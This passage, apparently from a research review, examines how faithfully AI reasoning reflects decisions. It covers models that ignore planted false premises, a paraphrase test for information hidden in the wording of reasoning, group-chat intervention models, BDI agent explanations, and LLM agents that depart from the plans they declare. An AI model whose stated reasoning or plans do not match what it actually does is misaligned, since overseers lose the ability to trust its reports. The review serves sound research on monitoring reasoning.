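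Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the question. Such remarks appear to help models recover. In logic problems, when the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated argument early on, adding "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by about 20 points.

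Paraphrasing the reasoning did the most consistent damage, even though it preserved the meaning. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less. This complicates the paraphrase test that Lanham and colleagues used to look for information hidden in the exact wording. Accuracy might drop after paraphrasing only because the new version lacks phrases such as "wait" and "let me check".

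von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models probably recover less often from mistakes on harder ones.

### Ignoring a false premise or correcting it

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) treats this kind of recovery as evidence of unfaithfulness. A GPT-4o agent answered questions step by step. Khanzadeh then reversed the logic of the first step, let the agent write the remaining steps again, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the new answer with the old one. If the two answers were nearly the same, the case counted as a violation.

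| Questions | Violations |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics | 20% |
| All 30 audited traces | 76.7% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost exactly its original answer. Khanzadeh argues that the reasoning is a performance and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

The figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall rate on 30 traces, and the rates for the three subjects cannot all come from a total of 30. The contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is still plausible, because a model can recall that humans are warming the climate but usually has to work out a long calculation. The contrast also resembles what Lanham and colleagues found.

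The larger problem is that the test counts two different events as the same failure. Suppose the agent writes that the false premise contradicts the evidence, then reasons from the corrected premise to its usual answer. The new reasoning accurately shows how the agent reached that answer, and calling it unfaithful would penalise the agent for catching a mistake. Now suppose the agent accepts the false premise, builds on it for several steps, and still gives its usual answer. That answer contradicts the written argument, so something else must have produced it.

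Khanzadeh acknowledges that the agent often notices the contradiction and reverts to what it knows, but doesn't report how many of the violations involved an explicit correction. Without that number, 76.7 per cent is at best an upper limit on how often the agent ignored its reasoning in this test. Researchers could get a better estimate by checking the new steps for corrections, or by keeping the whole altered argument fixed so that the agent can't revise it.

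Questions about well-known facts also suit this test poorly, because the model has good reason to reject the planted premise. The file-moving experiments, in which the agents usually followed the false reasoning, avoided this problem because a model can't know from its training whether beta.log is locked today. An agent that corrects false statements about the climate may therefore be much less able to correct false statements about its current task.

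### Auditing the reasoning before acting

If agents often draw bad conclusions from good premises, one remedy is to have them check their reasoning before they act. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAVeR that does this. The model writes four lines of reasoning, each in a different style, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. SAVeR picks two that differ in structure and audits each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and unsupported conclusions. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and SAVeR repeats the audit until it finds no faults or reaches ten rounds.

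In one example, the question was how many people an arena seats. One line of reasoning included a guess of 3,700, based on similar arenas that held between 3,500 and 4,000 people. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure quoted from a source.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages. The researchers did not report faults for the method that picks the better of two answers.

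| Method | Exactly correct answers | Faults per line of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 38.3% | 1.98 |
| Better of two answers | 42.9% | not reported |
| SAVeR without repair | 44.0% | 1.56 |
| Full SAVeR | 43.7% | 0.37 |

SAVeR was 5.4 points more accurate than ordinary reasoning. Writing two answers and choosing one was enough to achieve most of that gain. The repair step removed about three-quarters of the remaining faults but slightly lowered accuracy, by 0.3 points on these questions and 0.4 points on a second set.

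This suggests that many of the faults did not affect the answer. A fault can matter, as the arena guess shows, but a model can also reach the right answer through a badly supported argument. Repairing the argument then leaves the answer unchanged. Yuan and colleagues call repaired reasoning "faithful" because evidence supports each step. They did not test whether the model's answer depended on those steps, and they counted the faults with the same kind of audit that SAVeR uses to remove them.

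The extra drafts and audits also take time and computing power, which Yuan and colleagues say may not be worthwhile for simple tasks. Wang's poker agent would need much less help because it already writes its equity, pot odds and rule on separate lines. A short script could catch a call where the rule requires a raise.

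## An assistant that must decide whether to speak

An assistant in a group chat should usually stay silent. *Why2Speak*, by Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, measures what such an assistant gains or loses by reasoning in writing before it decides whether to speak. Their best assistant wrote no reasoning, and it got worse when they made it reason. They describe this as a trade-off between capability and auditability, but the two sides of the comparison had different training.

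### Scoring a choice between speech and silence

For *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4-turbo to generate roughly 16,000 discussions between two to six people and an AI assistant, based on topics from Yahoo Answers. The assistant usually joins in once or twice, for example to correct a fact or combine several views. People ask for its contribution by name only 14 per cent of the time. The model being tested reads the latest messages and outputs one symbol to speak or another to stay silent.

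About 13 per cent of moments in the dataset are labelled as needing speech. The label shows only that GPT-4-turbo made the assistant speak at that point, so a model that offers the same correction one message earlier is counted as wrong.

An assistant that never spoke would be right about 87 per cent of the time and of no use to anyone. Mendi and Bent therefore use a score called macro-F1, which gives speech and silence equal weight:

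```
precision = correct interventions / all interventions made
recall    = correct interventions / all moments that called for one
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1  = (F1 for speaking + F1 for silence) / 2
```

The F1 for silence uses the same formula, with silence in place of speech. The main test had 400 moments, and the published error rates fit a sample in which 38 called for speech and 362 for silence. On that sample, an assistant that never spoke would average about 0.475 across the two F1 scores.

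### Reasoning helps the untrained model

Mendi and Bent tested Qwen3-8B, one of the models from the file-moving experiments, and a copy they had trained to output the correct symbol directly. They call the copy a direct classifier. In the table, a missed intervention means the model stayed silent when it should have spoken, and a false intervention means the reverse.

| Model | Reasons first? | Macro-F1 | Missed interventions | False interventions |
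|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 0.096 | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Untrained | Yes | 0.536 | 57.9% | 23.2% |
| Direct classifier | No | 0.620 | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Direct classifier | Yes | 0.367 | 23.7% | 62.4% |

Without reasoning, the untrained model spoke at almost every opportunity. Reasoning made it selective, but it missed 22 of the 38 moments that called for speech. The direct classifier missed only three. It also interrupted slightly more often than the untrained model did with reasoning (100 times against 84), so its advantage comes entirely from speaking when it should. The two have almost the same accuracy, roughly 74 per cent. Which one is better depends on whether a missed correction does more harm than an interruption.

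The score of 0.096 is low largely because of the prompt, which told the model that it was "an epistemic facilitator" and asked whether to intervene. When Nama and colleagues used a prompt that asked for restraint, the same untrained model never spoke and scored 0.466 on their larger test set. So part of the jump from 0.096 to 0.536 comes from the first prompt suiting the model badly. The reasoning model does only slightly better than an assistant that never speaks.

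Results from other models are mixed and come from smaller samples. Reasoning raised the untrained Qwen3-30B's score from 0.104 to 0.494. A direct classifier trained from that model scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it. The 0.562 is still higher than the untrained model's 0.494, so training on the decision alone does not always make a model perform worse when it reasons. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.436 to 0.288, because the model interrupted far more often, and raised GPT-4o's slightly, from 0.462 to 0.501.

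### Three attempts to train the reasoning version

Mendi and Bent tried to make the reasoning model perform as well as the classifier. Training on the decision symbol alone produced the classifier. This training teaches the model to go straight from the conversation to a symbol and does not reward useful reasoning. Prompting the classifier to reason, or writing the start of the reasoning for it, lowered its score further.

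Mendi and Bent next tried to preserve the reasoning. The untrained model reasoned about each conversation in its own words, and training adjusted only the decision that followed. They kept only the cases where this reasoning led to the correct decision, because they regard a reason written after seeing the answer as a rationalisation. After training, the model still reasoned 99 per cent of the time. But it had learned only from cases it could already solve, so it had no examples of how to solve harder ones.

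Its score fell to 0.455 when speech was as common in the training data as in real use, and to 0.357 when half the training examples called for speech. Mendi and Bent describe the first result as stable, although it is well below the original 0.536. Their explanation of the second is more convincing. The model could still distinguish moments that called for speech from those that didn't about as well as before, but the training had made it more likely to speak.

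The third attempt used reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at the same conversation, and training compares each attempt with the group:

```
advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group
```

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If all eight attempts wrongly choose silence, each earns 0 and so does the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups were unanimous, whether right or wrong. Mendi and Bent made the attempts more varied, doubled their number and trained for longer, which cut the unanimous groups to about 3 in 16, but the score did not improve. A shortage of signal is therefore at most part of the explanation, unless the remaining unanimous groups contained most of the mistakes that mattered.

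With a reward for correct decisions, the model scored 0.520. A second reward added a 30 per cent bonus when a correct decision depended on the reasoning, that is, when the model decided differently with its reasoning cut short or left out. The two versions of this reward scored 0.549 and 0.500. Reliance on the reasoning varied more between repeated runs with the *same* reward than between rewards, so these results give no reason to prefer any of them. The bonus also did not make the reasoning more faithful, unlike the training on planted hints described earlier, which succeeded.

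With a heavier penalty for missed interventions, the model missed only 15.8 per cent of them, but it interrupted at 79 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

### How a change of mode misleads the tests

The bonus probably failed because of how it measured dependence on the reasoning. Disturbing the untrained model's reasoning pushes it back towards its default of speaking at every turn, whatever the removed text contained. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning in half, 27.7 per cent of the model's decisions changed, but 40.3 per cent changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. The changes after the cut therefore don't show that the missing half mattered.

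The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the content contributes. The bonus counted every change of decision, so the model could receive it if its decision depended on whether any text came first, even if the content made no difference.

Almost all the changes were from silence to speech. A model that had already decided to speak could not change in that direction, which is the only reason decisions to stay silent seem to depend on the reasoning much more than decisions to speak.

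Rare events also distort tests that use probes of a model's internal activity, because a probe that always predicted silence would be right about nine times in ten. Mendi and Bent instead measured how often a probe ranks a random decision to speak above a random decision to stay silent, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.664, barely more than the 0.631 scored by a simple program using the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed near 0.664 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. The score for the direct classifier was 0.997 before the model had written anything.

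This suggests that the reasoning model decides while it reasons, and rather late. The evidence is not conclusive, because reasoning often ends by stating a decision, and a probe at that point may only be detecting that statement. These figures come from three-line extracts. On complete conversations, the probe also detected a modest sign of the decision before the reasoning began.

The stated reasons were even harder to check. GPT-5 sorted them into categories such as "factual correction", and these matched the dataset's own categories 38 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 47 per cent after. But two people who sorted a sample of the same reasons agreed only 38 per cent of the time, so the categories are too vague to support a strong conclusion.

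### A fairer comparison

The evidence for the trade-off is mainly the difference between 0.620 and 0.536, but the direct classifier had been trained on labelled examples of the task and the reasoning model had not. When neither was trained, reasoning scored higher. The experiments therefore show that training easily improved direct decisions and that two ways of training the reasoning version failed, but not that a trained model must decide better without reasoning.

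In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether a given person would speak next in transcripts of meetings, company earnings calls and the television series *Friends*. One copy learned to output only the decision, and the other learned to write a one-sentence reason first. On the *Friends* data, the copy that gave reasons was right 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other. The lead shrinks to about 2 points if speech and silence are given equal weight.

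That result comes from one model on one dataset, and two other models that Bhagtani and colleagues trained without reasoning scored above 72 per cent on the same data. Still, reasoning did not reduce accuracy when both copies of the model were trained.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasons used for training after seeing the correct answers, a practice that Mendi and Bent avoided. Such reasons may teach a model which features of a conversation matter, much as supplied explanations helped the agents in the odd-one-out experiments described earlier. They may also teach it to write good justifications even when these have nothing to do with its decisions. Bhagtani and colleagues compared the two copies' decisions, but not the faithfulness of the reasons.

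A stronger direct classifier could also widen the gap. Nama and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, to a macro-F1 of 0.739, well above the 0.620 in *Why2Speak*, although they used a different prompt and a much larger test set. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a direct model and a reasoning model on the same examples with equal care, then test both on far more than 38 moments that call for speech.

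### When a request for reasons changes the answer

Even a short explanation can alter a decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between two gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They asked for the choice alone, or with either a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. They compared the models' choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

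One-sentence explanations brought most models closer to that agent. Mathematical explanations often moved them away again, which is surprising because working out an average payoff is mathematics. More than half of the models trained for reasoning barely changed, perhaps because they work through the problem even when nobody asks for an explanation.

A cautious person can sensibly prefer a smaller, safer payoff, so these shifts are not necessarily gains or losses in accuracy. Ge and colleagues also did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. If the explanation came afterwards, only the request for it could have affected the choice. All the choices were variations on three pairs of gambles.

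The gain was much larger and easier to judge in a test of physics questions about pictures. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) made models fill in a fixed form before answering. For a block on a slope, the form would state the block's position and the forces on it, the change that follows, and the resulting state. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 73.2 per cent of questions correctly with the form and 31.4 per cent without it.

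The comparison exaggerates the value of the form because the other prompt asked for only the final answer, without written reasoning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning might have produced much of the same gain. The form also changed 84 per cent of the answers, about twice the net improvement, so many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another or made a right answer wrong.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. In Bourigault's main results, 18 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's correct answers came with a description that was physically impossible or inconsistent, as did 42 per cent of those from the weakest of the seven models. Bourigault treats the form as a set of claims that a user can check, not as a record of the model's computation.

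### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers first developed chain-of-thought prompting for arithmetic and other problems with several steps, and it is still most useful there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for two small models from 2024 on 25 tasks. Reasoning raised their average scores by 23 and 25 points, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics problems from 9 to 85 per cent. It made both models worse at recommending films and at spotting the funniest misspelling of a name.

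 Both of those tasks depend more on taste than on calculation.

Sorting texts by topic or sentiment needs little calculation either. Across five such datasets, Guo, Zhang and Qin found in *TextReasoningBench* (2026) that simple reasoning typically improved large models' results by 1 to 3 per cent. More elaborate methods, which explore and combine several lines of reasoning, often did no better than a direct answer and sometimes did worse.

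Whether reasoning helps depends on the model as well as the task. On one task in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), spotting anachronisms, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 77.6 to 67.2 per cent but raised that of the 7B version from 75.2 to 87.0 per cent.

Newer models still lose accuracy on some tasks:

- Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning on character-level text tasks when its prompt included one example, according to *SyntaxBench* (2026).
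- All three sizes of Qwen-3.5 that *PerSo* (2026) covers got slightly worse at identifying people's beliefs in persuasive conversations. The largest fell from 80.5 to 79.0 per cent. Reasoning was most useful for identifying emotions.
- Reasoning had little effect, or a harmful one, on some tasks that mainly require a model to perceive what is in an image, as *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports.

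A common explanation is that reasoning helps with computation and hinders recognition. This fits most of these results but is hard to apply in advance. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models did better on four of six benchmarks and worse on LogiQA2, which it classes as a pattern-matching task. LogiQA2 is a set of logic questions, so many people would have expected reasoning to help.

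The closest parallel to the group-chat assistant is a safety filter, which must also pick out rare cases without raising too many false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested one such filter with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy. But with false alarms limited to 1 per cent of harmless texts, the filter caught 13.8 per cent of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0 per cent without.

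This is because reasoning made the models more confident in their mistakes. In one case, a model raised its estimate that a harmless message was unsafe from 9 per cent to 99 per cent as it reasoned. An operator can normally reduce false alarms by acting only on the most confident warnings, but that doesn't work if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. In a related test of detecting answers that their sources did not support, averaging the scores from the two modes kept most of the benefits of each.

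A meeting assistant allowed to interrupt wrongly only once in a hundred silent moments would need the same kind of test. Mendi and Bent compared their assistants only at whatever thresholds the models used. At those thresholds, even the direct classifier interrupted wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

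## An agent that answers why-questions from its own goals and plans

The group-chat assistant's reasons were hard to check because a neural network made the decision. In a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, a programmer writes the decision rules, so the agent can answer "why did you do that?" by looking up the rules it used. The design is decades old and needs no language model. It is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

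In a BDI agent, these words refer to data. A belief is a stored fact, such as "Ann is in her office". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan or goal that the agent has committed itself to. The programmer also writes a library of plans. Each plan has a goal it serves, a condition for using it, and a list of steps. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, describe a typical cycle:

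1. The agent updates its beliefs and goals from what it perceives.
2. It finds plans that fit them and adds these to its intentions.
3. It picks an intention to work on.
4. It carries out the next step. If that step is itself a goal, it looks for another plan.

A *goal-plan tree* shows how the agent's goals and plans are related. Unlike a plan for a single run, it includes options the agent may never use.

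### Choosing where to get coffee

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use this example:

```
get coffee (choose one)
├─ kitchen coffee                    if a staff card is available
│   ├─ get a card (choose one)
│   │   ├─ get own card              if the agent has one
│   │   └─ get a colleague's card    if a colleague is available
│   ├─ go to the kitchen
│   └─ get the coffee
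├─ office coffee                     if Ann is in her office
│   └─ go to the office, take a pod, get the coffee
└─ shop coffee                       if the agent has money
    └─ go to the shop, pay, get the coffee
```

Kitchen coffee is free but bad, Ann's is free and good, and the shop's is very good but expensive. The agent's preferences among these options can depend on quality, price and distance.

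Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could use either its own card or a colleague's. It decides on kitchen coffee and gets its own card. To explain why it got the card, a program climbs the tree from that action and collects six factors:

- *the goal*: the agent wanted kitchen coffee
- *beliefs that made the action possible*: a staff card was available, and the agent had its own
- *a belief that ruled out an alternative*: Ann was not in her office
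- *preferences between the remaining options*: the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee

The program leaves out the goal "get coffee" because "kitchen coffee" is more informative. It can also give the reason for a preference, for example that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. If the agent goes to Ann's office, finds she has just left and goes to the shop instead, the explanation includes the failed attempt.

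### How much explanation people want

Six factors are a lot to include in an explanation of one trip to fetch a card. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues had already studied how much people want to hear in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*. They built characters for training simulations, such as firefighters, that used the same goals and beliefs to act and to explain themselves. Eight navy instructors wrote 88 explanations of the characters' actions, of which 62 contained a single goal or belief and 26 contained two. After two more studies, the researchers recommended giving the goal and the belief directly above the action in the tree.

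Winikoff and colleagues replaced such fixed patterns with a general algorithm and added preferences. In their two surveys, people ranked explanations of the same behaviour and tended to favour those that included preferences. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with only one factor were too short. A useful explanation therefore has to be selective, but should not always be limited to one factor.

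### Why this rather than that?

People often ask why an agent did one thing *rather than another*, and the alternative they have in mind shows what they want to know. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses that alternative to filter the full explanation.

To answer "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds where the paths to the two actions separate, which is at "get a card". It drops the factors that belong only to decisions higher up the tree, because these apply equally to both actions. Two of the six factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one.

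How many factors the rules remove depends on the question. If someone asks why the agent got its card instead of setting off for the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree and the same rules keep all six factors, even Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. If the question names no alternative, the program combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have started on instead.

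To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two kinds of explanation for every action and every valid alternative. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees, one for controlling a lift and one for planning deliveries.

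In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari look for the event that ruled out the alternative the user asks about. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Their method searches the robot's log and finds the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge.

### When a full explanation was worse than none

Winikoff also tested the explanations in an online survey. Of 161 responses, Winikoff removed 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent trust ratings, leaving 104. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none.

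In one situation, the robot had no mixer and mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation included the missing mixer and two goals, making the mix and making pancakes. The contrastive explanation included only the missing mixer.

The table shows each group's median trust on a five-point scale. The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
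|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

People trusted each machine significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

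Part of the drone's result may have a simpler cause, an apparent mistake in its full explanations. In two situations where the drone was delivering supplies, the full explanation included "I have a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanations left this line out. The line can't have caused the two drops in confidence, because they occurred in other situations.

All the participants then compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In both situations where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one was based on an alternative that they probably didn't have in mind. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the alternative was tossing it, so the contrastive explanation mentioned the spatula but not that the first side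 was ready. When the drone flew to a charging station, the alternative was charging immediately, so the explanation gave the drone's location but left out its low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative.

The machines acted sensibly in these situations, so more trust was appropriate. The survey does not show whether either kind of explanation would help people notice a bad decision. Participants rated their own understanding instead of predicting what the machine would do next, and contrastive explanations significantly improved that rating in only one situation.

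In an earlier experiment, Harbers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people work with a BDI agent. Sixteen people each teamed up with an agent to collect coloured blocks in a set order. In one session the agent reported only what it saw and did, and in the other it also gave its goals, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". Teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without. People rated their sense of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without, but their rating of how well they understood its reasons hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the task was too simple, since people could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it had few participants and times varied by about 100 seconds.

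### Why the answers can be faithful

The Frogger narrator received only the board and the move, so its explanation was a guess at the reason. A BDI agent can include Ann's absence in its answer because it checked whether she was in her office before it chose the kitchen. It builds the answer after acting, but from the same conditions and preferences that selected the action. It is also easy to run an intervention test by changing one belief or preference and rerunning the agent to see whether it chooses differently.

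An agent can answer why-questions this way only if the explanation uses the plans it actually ran. A goal-plan tree lists the possible plans but doesn't record when the agent used them, which causes problems if the agent repeats an action or a plan calls itself. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a log that records each plan the agent used, with the time and the agent's beliefs at that moment.

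In one example, a cleaning robot moves from place to place until it finds rubbish. If asked why it picked something up at step 2, the robot can answer that it believed there was rubbish there, which ruled out its plan for moving on. It can also report that there was none at step 1.

AgentSpeaX includes a preference in an explanation only if it has separate information about one. The robot's programming language, Jason, tries plans in the order they appear in the program and uses the first whose condition holds, so "I preferred this plan" could misdescribe the choice.

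AgentSpeaX is still a prototype, and its developers converted the robot's log by hand for this example. It also ignores any step whose conditions and effects it hasn't been given. The developers argue that this can make an explanation less detailed but never wrong. A reader could still be misled if the missing detail was the deciding one.

The programmer's choices affect the answers too. Harbers and colleagues point out that two trees can produce identical behaviour but different explanations. A character might explain cycling to the shop with "because I want to go to the shop" or "because I want to buy ingredients", depending on which goal the explanation uses. They also suggest adding beliefs that are always true, because these give trainees useful background without changing what the character does. But citing such a belief as a reason for an action wrongly suggests that it influenced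 the action.

### What the answers leave out

The coffee agent can explain why it chose the kitchen over the shop, but not why its programmer left out tea. Tea isn't in the tree, so the program can't compare it with the agent's choice. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a documentation page for the agent programming language GOAL, describes research from the early 1990s that found the same limit in older AI systems. Much of the knowledge needed to explain those systems was known to their designers but not recorded in the software. Designers would have to record their reasons separately, including why they rejected other options.

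The agent also cannot explain decisions made by a learned component. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot design in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and machine learning handles narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. All information passes through the part of the system that contains the agent and its explainer.

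Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. An operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and it replies that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. If a vision network had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, that reply would still be faithful to the agent's choice of route, but it would not explain the network's mistake. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator the camera image to check for the obstacle.

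The rover could also explain why it won't do something. If a safety inspector asked why it can't go to a certain waypoint, the explainer would have the agent evaluate that instruction without moving, then report that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. Engineers can also mathematically check the agent's program against safety rules before the rover enters the store. This check covers what the agent decides given its beliefs, so it would not catch a wrong belief about where the drums are. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they wrote the paper.

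### The cost of writing every plan by hand

Explaining an action does not change what a BDI agent chooses, though keeping the necessary records takes extra computing, which could delay decisions in a real-time system. The larger drawback is that the agent can use only plans that people have written. Someone has to anticipate each situation, write the conditions and, if the agent is to explain its preferences, describe those too. Luckcuck and colleagues' design calls for plans written in advance for the robot's particular mission and environment.

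If the coffee agent has no money, no staff card is available and Ann is out, it gets no coffee, even if there is a free machine in the lobby. It can explain precisely why each of its three options was unavailable, but it can't find a fourth. None of these studies compares a BDI agent's success rate with that of an agent that isn't limited to a fixed set of options, so they do not show how much this limit reduces task accuracy.

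Language models could write some of the missing plans, but *AgentSpeaX* warns that this may make the agent's behaviour harder to trace, because generated plans lack a stable structure.

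## Language-model agents that declare a plan and then carry it out

Unlike a BDI agent, which can use only the plans that people wrote for it, a language model can write a new plan for each task, including tasks that nobody foresaw. A supervisor can read this plan before the agent acts, but how much the supervisor learns from it depends on how the system uses the plan. Some developers have ordinary code run the plan step by step, while others put it in the model's prompt as advice, which the model can depart from at any point.

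### A plan written as a graph of tool calls

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, describe LLMCompiler, a system in which code runs the plan. A language model acts as the planner. Its prompt lists the available tools, such as a web search and a calculator, gives rules for writing a graph of dependent steps, and can include a few examples. One sample question is how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. In simplified notation, the planner writes:

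```
$1 = search("Microsoft market value")
$2 = search("Apple market value")
$3 = calculate("$2 / $1")
```

In the last line, $1 and $2 are placeholders for results that don't exist yet. They also define the links in the graph:

```
$1 search Microsoft ──┐
                      ├──> $3 calculate ──> answer
$2 search Apple ──────┘
```

The code sends both searches to the executor at once, because neither depends on the other's result. When the two market values come back, the code substitutes them for $1 and $2 and runs the calculation. A language model then reads the results and writes the answer. In some tasks the right next step depends on earlier results, so the planner can also write a new graph once it has them. The researchers used this for a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

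The main benefit was speed. On questions that compare two things, GPT-3.5 took 4.0 seconds with LLMCompiler and 7.1 seconds with ReAct, the loop of thought, action and observation described earlier. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.0 and 62.5 per cent.

LLMCompiler improved accuracy more on tasks where the ReAct agent tended to repeat itself or stop too soon. On questions that needed both searches and arithmetic, LLaMA-2 70B scored 68.1 per cent with LLMCompiler and 59.6 per cent with ReAct, which repeated earlier tool calls in about a fifth of the questions. On a simulated shopping website, GPT-4 succeeded in 55.6 per cent of tasks with LLMCompiler and 35.2 per cent with ReAct. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the LLMCompiler agent opening every item its search returned, while the ReAct agent often chose one before it had enough information. These models date from 2023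 or earlier, and newer ones may make such mistakes less often.

Because the code runs the graph, the graph accurately shows which results went into each step. If the answer is wrong because one search returned an old market value, a reader can trace the error to that search. The graph doesn't show why the planner chose those searches, or how the model turned the results into its final answer.

### Recording the options that the agent rejected

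A plan can also record the options an agent rejected. Raza and colleagues include these in their Minimal Explanation Packet, the decision record mentioned in the first section. The packet also contains the plan graph, tool logs, any safety rules the decision triggered, and a digital signature. In their example, which appears to come from an agent that answers questions about images, the rejected option is a Bing search.

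Before the system releases a decision, a software gate checks the signature, compares the packet with the original log, and measures how closely the executed steps match the plan. If the match is below a chosen threshold, the gate alerts a person and reverses the decision.

The packet is a proposal its designers have not tested. Its list of rejected options would be especially hard to verify. The gate can detect whether someone altered the list, but not whether the agent considered a Bing search and rejected it. The example also gives no reason for the rejection, whereas a BDI agent can name the condition that ruled an option out. The plan's steps are easier to check because the log shows what the agent did.

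### Three ways to use a plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, made that check on a large scale. They ran the same models on the same tasks under three conditions:

- *No plan*: the agent works in an ordinary ReAct loop, choosing one action at a time.
- *Plan as advice*: the model chooses a type of plan and writes one. The plan then goes into the prompt of the same ReAct loop, and nothing forces the agent to follow it.
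- *Enforced plan*: the model chooses a type of plan, and ordinary code passes the task to an executor built for that type.

The model chooses from four types, which the researchers call planning modes:

| Mode | What its executor does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Writes a complete list of steps and works through it without changing it |
| Sequential | Carries out one step, looks at the result, and revises the remaining steps if necessary |
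| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps, and hands each step to a worker |
| Search | Writes up to four competing plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a language model judge which attempt went best |

Search suits only tasks that the agent can restart. An agent can reset a simulated kitchen between attempts, but it cannot make four flight bookings and keep the best one.

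The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, the text game used in the ReAct experiments, and on website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena. They also tried to fix real bugs from public software projects, collected in SWE-bench Verified.

### How often agents kept to a plan given as advice

The researchers used a program to check whether an agent had followed its advisory plan. The program looks for an action matching each step, in the planned order. It allows extra actions, but a run fails if any step is missing or out of order. In one run, the plan was to go to a countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent found the mug only at a second countertop, but the run passed because the agent still completed every step in order.

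Another agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. It had written one plan for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. It opened the fridge, took the tomato from the countertop, and then spent 16 actions at the microwave without going to the bin.

The table shows how often runs kept the declared structure. Each range covers the three models.

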